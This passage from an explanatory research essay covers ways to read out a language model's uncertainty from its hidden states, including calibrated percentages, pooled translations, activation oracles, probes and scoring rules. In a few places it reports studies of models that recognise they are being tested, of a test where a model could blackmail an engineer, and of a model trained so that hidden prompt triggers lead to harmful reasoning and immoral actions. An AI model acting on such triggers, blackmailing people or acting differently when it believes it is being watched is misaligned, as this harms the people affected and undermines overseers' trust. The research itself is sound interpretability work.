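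Nobody can compute these quantities directly for free text, so the researchers use a fill-in-the-blank test. They remove a word from a fresh answer, such as the word after "Edmund" in an answer to "Who was the first Australian prime minister?" A second model, the judge, predicts the missing word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading 50 sampled answers. In the paper's illustration, the judge gives "Barton" 70% and "Deakin" 28% after the summary, compared with 78% and 18% after the samples. The score is the distance between the two sets of predictions, averaged over many words, answers and questions, and a lower score is better.

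To validate the test, Kirchhof and colleagues compared good summaries with "almost-good" ones, which were accurate but left out some possibilities or details. The test scored the good summary higher in 93.2% of cases, while a language model that rated the summaries directly did so in only 47.3%. In 80.1% of cases, the test also scored summaries with percentages higher than summaries that joined the same options with "or". Stating weights therefore raises a text's score on this test, but barely raises the reconstruction score of an autoencoder.

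The test is less reliable on a single question. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers could calculate the true distance between the stated and actual percentages. The test's scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with that distance, slightly lower than the 0.76 for a language model's direct ratings. When averaged over a whole dataset, both methods ranked the types of summary perfectly.

### Models describe their own answers poorly

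Kirchhof and colleagues then asked 20 models to describe all the answers they considered possible. As a baseline, they scored each model's most probable answer alone. The table shows four of the models, with scores multiplied by 1,000.

| Model | Single answer | Description on request | Description after reasoning | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
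| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Asking for a description never improved the score by more than 2 points over the single answer, and often made it worse. Sampling 20 answers, putting them back in the prompt and asking the same model to summarize them improved the score for every model except the smallest. This took about 4.5 seconds per question instead of 1.6.

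A single answer is a strong baseline because models often give the same answer every time. Qwen2.5 72B did so on half the questions, where a list of alternatives can only mislead. Its descriptions still listed several options on 67% of those questions, compared with 85% of the questions where its answers varied, so they only weakly reflected the model's actual uncertainty.

Training didn't fix this. Kirchhof and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 summaries of sampled answers. Its scores improved on the training questions but not on new ones, which suggests it memorized the summaries.

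These results are a reason not to judge a readout by its format, since an invented list of alternatives can be worse than a single story. But they don't show that translators would fail in the same way, because the models in these experiments had to describe their own answers without seeing any samples, whereas a translator receives the hidden state as input.

### From answers to hidden hypotheses

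Kirchhof and colleagues define a model's beliefs in a footnote as the answers it could give if sampled many times. By their criterion, "Blicket, with certainty" would therefore be an ideal summary for a model that always answers "blicket" to the Rex puzzle, even if its thoughts held both wug and zug.

The criterion could reflect the frontier more closely if A and B were next steps written from the same continuous thought, instead of final answers. "Wug 60%, zug 40%" would then score better than "wug". But, as with any sampled continuations, someone would still have to edit the thought to show that it held both names.

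### Five readouts for the Rex puzzle

Suppose again that the thought after dax holds wug at 0.6 and zug at 0.4. The table shows what five kinds of readout might report if they worked well, and how much work each one takes.

| Design | Possible readout | Work for each thought |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence with percentages | "The next step is wug (60%) or zug (40%)" | One short text |
| Pooled translations | Wug in 12 of 20 texts, zug in 8 | 20 texts, then sorting |
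| Vocabulary table | "wug" 0.60, "zug" 0.40 | One pass through the output layer |
| Tree of continuations | Wug in 60 runs, all leading to blicket; zug in 40, with no further step | 100 continuations, then sorting |
| Probes | Wug present: 0.9; zug present: 0.8 | One short calculation per hypothesis, after training on labelled examples |

### Percentages in a sentence

The sentence is the easiest to read, and there is some evidence that language models can learn to write useful percentages. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) reports that models, especially smaller ones, are better calibrated when they spread probability over several candidate answers than when they state one confidence for one answer. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports one exception on olympiad mathematics, where a 4-billion-parameter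 Qwen model was worse calibrated with a distribution than with a single number.

Part of the benefit may come from comparing candidates before choosing numbers. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) also attributes part of the benefit to a "none of the above" option, which lets the model assign probability to all of its candidates being wrong. The evaluation found that hedging words such as "probably" were harder to convert into reliable confidence scores than explicit numbers.

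In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write several answers with a confidence for each. The reward was the number of correct answers minus the average squared gap between each confidence and the truth (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). On a set of medical cases, the model's confidence that at least one of its three diagnoses was right differed from the actual rate by about 2 points on average. When the model was trained with a reward for correct answers alone, the difference was 13 points.

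On trivia questions with key information removed, it was still 44 points. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, even though fewer than 30% of its sets contained the right answer. The habit may also appear in one of the medical examples, where the model ranks tuberculosis first, pneumonia second and bronchitis third, then gives them 40%, 30% and 30%. Several diagnoses can be correct in that dataset, so the confidences didn't need to total 100%, and the tie between pneumonia and bronchitis contradicts the ranking. A translator with this habit would split 100% between wug and zug even if most of the thought's weight were on other hypotheses, or if it couldn't read the thought at all.

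Existing translators don't write useful confidence percentages. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four activation oracles, which are translators that answer questions about another model's hidden states. Each target model had learned to give hints about one of 20 secret words without writing it, and the oracle had to name the word. When asked for its confidence from 0 to 100, one oracle wrote "100" almost every time. Another gave higher confidence, on average, when it was wrong than when it was right.

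Even a well-calibrated percentage may not measure what the reader wants to know. Puri and colleagues trained their percentages to match the chance that an answer is correct. In another method, Verbalized Sampling, the model writes several responses with a probability for each. *Hearsay or Fact?* explains that the method's developers compared those probabilities with how often each answer occurs in a body of text. Neither the chance of being correct nor the frequency in text is the weight of a hypothesis in a vector. "Zug 40%" could mean that zug has 40% of the weight, or that the translator gives a 40% chance that zug is present at all, so a readout should state which quantity it reports.

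### Pooling many translations

Someone can run a translator many times and count how often it writes each hypothesis, instead of having it write percentages. To pool explanations in a simple way, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic ran their autoencoder on the last ten tokens of each text and checked how often the claims in the final explanation had also appeared in the explanations for earlier tokens. Recurring claims were more likely to be true, so the researchers give them more credence.

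They use a different rule to detect whether a model suspects that it is being tested. They pick 50 random tokens from the model's response, generate one explanation for each, and have a grader check whether any explanation indicates that the model recognises a test. A single positive explanation flags the whole transcript. The rule flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations.

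This kind of rule detects whether something appears at all, so its result depends heavily on the number of explanations. If each explanation had an independent 1% chance of a false mention, 50 of them would flag about 40% of transcripts. The rule can also miss a brief thought. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the rule found less awareness of being tested than the model had openly expressed, because it covered only 50 tokens of a response several thousand tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and warn that a measured rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

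Pooling across positions is riskier with continuous thoughts, because each thought may represent a different stage of the reasoning. "Zug" might appear only in the thought after "dax" and then fade. In a model that took the shortcut, "blicket" would appear in every thought. A rule that keeps only recurring claims would keep "blicket" and discard "zug", the alternative a distributional readout is supposed to reveal. Translating the same thought many times would be better.

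Estimating weights from repeated translations takes many tokens with an autoencoder, which writes about 500 per explanation. Twenty explanations for each of CODI's six thoughts would take around 60,000 tokens, for a problem whose written solution fits on a line or two. Twenty samples also give only rough weights. If a hypothesis appears in 40% of translations, its estimated weight has a standard error of 11 percentage points, and one that appears in 10% has a 12% chance of being missing from all twenty.

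Pooling also requires deciding which texts express the same hypothesis. "Via wug" and "so a wug" should count as the same one, but "wug or zug" should count toward both wug and zug. If a translator wrote "wug or zug" every time, both names would have a frequency of 100%, and the pool would not show their relative weights. Pooling recovers weights only when each translation names one candidate, so it suits single-story translators best.

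### Why frequencies are not weights

Suppose a translator gives "wug" a probability of 0.6 and "zug" 0.4 as its next word. If it translates the same thought many times at a sampling temperature of 1, wug appears in 60% of the translations. Lower temperatures favor the more probable word, so wug appears in 79% at a temperature of 0.3 and 55% at 2.

Torrielli and colleagues measured this effect with the secret words by sampling 20 answers from an oracle and using the share of the most common answer as its confidence. With an oracle for Gemma-2-9B, confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 61 percentage points at a temperature of 0.3, 18 points at 1.0, and 4 points at 1.75. Accuracy stayed between 20% and 22%. The best temperature varied between oracles, but they could choose it well with only five labelled words, by finding where the average agreement on those words matched the accuracy.

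This calibration shows how far to trust a translator when there is one hidden fact to find. Each target model had one secret word, so there was no true weight of 0.4 to recover. For Rex, calibration would instead have to mean that in thoughts for which 40% of translations name zug, zug's actual weight averages 40%. Checking this requires thoughts whose weights someone already knows.

Agreement also doesn't show that the translations come from the thought. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a standard objection, called text inversion, that a translator may reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that. The Rex prompt includes the statement that every dax is a wug and a zug, so a translator that recovered it could split its answers between the two names regardless of what the thought contained. The secret-word task avoids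 this problem because the word never appears in the text.

A translator can also detect information that the frequencies of its sampled answers don't show. When none of an oracle's 20 sampled answers named the secret word, Torrielli and colleagues gave the oracle a list of all 20 candidate words and compared the probabilities it assigned to them. The secret word had the highest probability in 23–30% of these cases, compared with 5% for guessing. In free text, much of the probability had gone to generic words such as "secret" and "password".

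Scoring the listed candidates was the best method overall. Across the four oracles, it picked the right word 53–65% of the time, compared with 22–43% for ordinary free-text answers, and its confidence best separated right answers from wrong ones. It suits puzzles like ProsQA, where the prompt names every candidate. It is harder to use in an open-ended investigation, because someone has to think of a hypothesis before the translator can score it.

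### Tables, trees and probes

A vocabulary table needs no translator and takes very little computing. A researcher can scale the candidates' probabilities so that they add up to 1, but this can make tiny probabilities look like a strong preference. If wug had a probability of 0.0006 and zug 0.0004, the table would show 60% and 40%. It should therefore also give the probability left over for everything else. The table also doesn't show how the names are related.

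A tree of continuations keeps alternatives on separate branches and shows the order of steps along each one. Building a tree requires a model that can switch from thoughts to words at any point, as Coconut can when its training mixes the stages. With 100 runs, the estimated share for a branch taken about 40% of the time has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, but each fork leaves fewer runs per branch. If each of six steps had three equally likely branches, 100 runs would reach at most 100 of the 729 paths. Like any set of samples, the tree also can't show whether a branch was already in the thought.

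Probes test one named hypothesis at a time. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, trained a GPT-2 Coconut model on stories about moral choices. One trigger in the prompt went with training examples that reasoned about harmful options but ended in a moral action. Adding a second trigger made the action immoral as well. Ramjee then trained a linear probe for each of the six thoughts z,

p = σ(w·z + b)

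where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probe learned to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the second. Ramjee tested it on prompts with only the first trigger and prompts with neither, which nearly always led to moral actions. It was right 89.4% of the time on the first thought and 58.3% on the sixth.

Ramjee concludes that the harmful reasoning is most visible early and then fades. But the prompts in both comparisons differ in whether they contain the first trigger. The probe may only be detecting traces of that trigger, which could also fade with each thought. A probe for zug would have the same problem if zug appeared in the prompt only when it was a reachable next step.

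A calibrated probe score of 0.8 for zug means that 80% of similar thoughts in the training data had the label "zug present", not that zug has a weight of 0.8. Separate probes can therefore give wug 0.9 and zug 0.8 without contradiction, and these scores don't show which hypothesis has more weight. Probes also give no information about hypotheses they weren't trained to find.

### Grading a readout when the frontier is known

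If researchers know the true weights, they can grade any readout that gives numbers. They should use a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to a readout that reports the true probabilities. The two best-known rules of this kind are the log score and the Brier score. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such rules to train models to state their confidence.

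We can grade a readout for Rex by drawing one hypothesis at random, with a 60% chance of wug and a 40% chance of zug, and scoring the readout against it. The log score is −log₂ of the probability the readout gave to the drawn hypothesis. The Brier score counts the drawn hypothesis as 1 and the other as 0, and adds up the squared differences from the readout. Lower is better for both scores. For a readout of wug 80% and zug 20%, the Brier score is 0.08 if the draw is wug and 1.28 if it is zug, for an average of 0.56.

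| Readout | Average log score (bits) | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Wug 60%, zug 40% | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| Wug 50%, zug 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Wug 80%, zug 20% | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| Wug 97%, zug 3% | 2.05 | 0.75 |
| Wug 100% | Infinite | 0.80 |

Even the true weights don't score zero, because the draw is uncertain, so the relevant measure is the excess over the best possible score. For the log score, that excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier to measure how much a sentence loses. The log score's penalty for false certainty has no upper limit, so one missing hypothesis can dominate the average for a whole test. The Brier score's penalty is less severe, which would make it easier to use with translators that often omit something.

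A scoring rule that isn't proper can score a single story above the true weights. Suppose a readout's score were the probability it gave to the hypothesis drawn, with higher scores being better. "Wug 100%" would score 0.60 on average, while the true weights would score 0.52.

Scoring also depends on whether the true frontier is a set of competing options or a set of nodes that are all present. In the hand-built transformer that searches in parallel, the second thought contains both wug and zug in full, so the correct readout is 100% for each. The scorer can grade each name separately, with 1 for a node in the thought and 0 for any other. Averaged over wug, zug, blicket and gorple, the Brier score is 0.13 for "wug 60%, zug 40%" and 0.25 for "wug 100%" alone. The average must include names that the readout leaves out. The calibration part of Puri and colleagues' reward covers only the listed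 answers, so by itself it would give "wug 100%" a perfect score. Their separate reward for each correct answer encourages the model to list more.

In trained models, it is hard to find cases where the weights on the hypotheses are known. The blends suggested earlier as training examples for a translator could also serve as test cases, if researchers first check that the model treats a blend as two hypotheses held at once.

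Blends would also help detect a translator that works only from the prompt. Suppose half the blends for the same puzzle hold wug at 0.9 and zug at 0.1, and the other half hold the reverse. A translator that ignored the thought and always wrote "wug 50%, zug 50%" would be perfectly calibrated, because wug's weight averages 50%. But its log score would be 1 bit, worse than the 0.47 bits of a translator that could tell the two kinds of blend apart.
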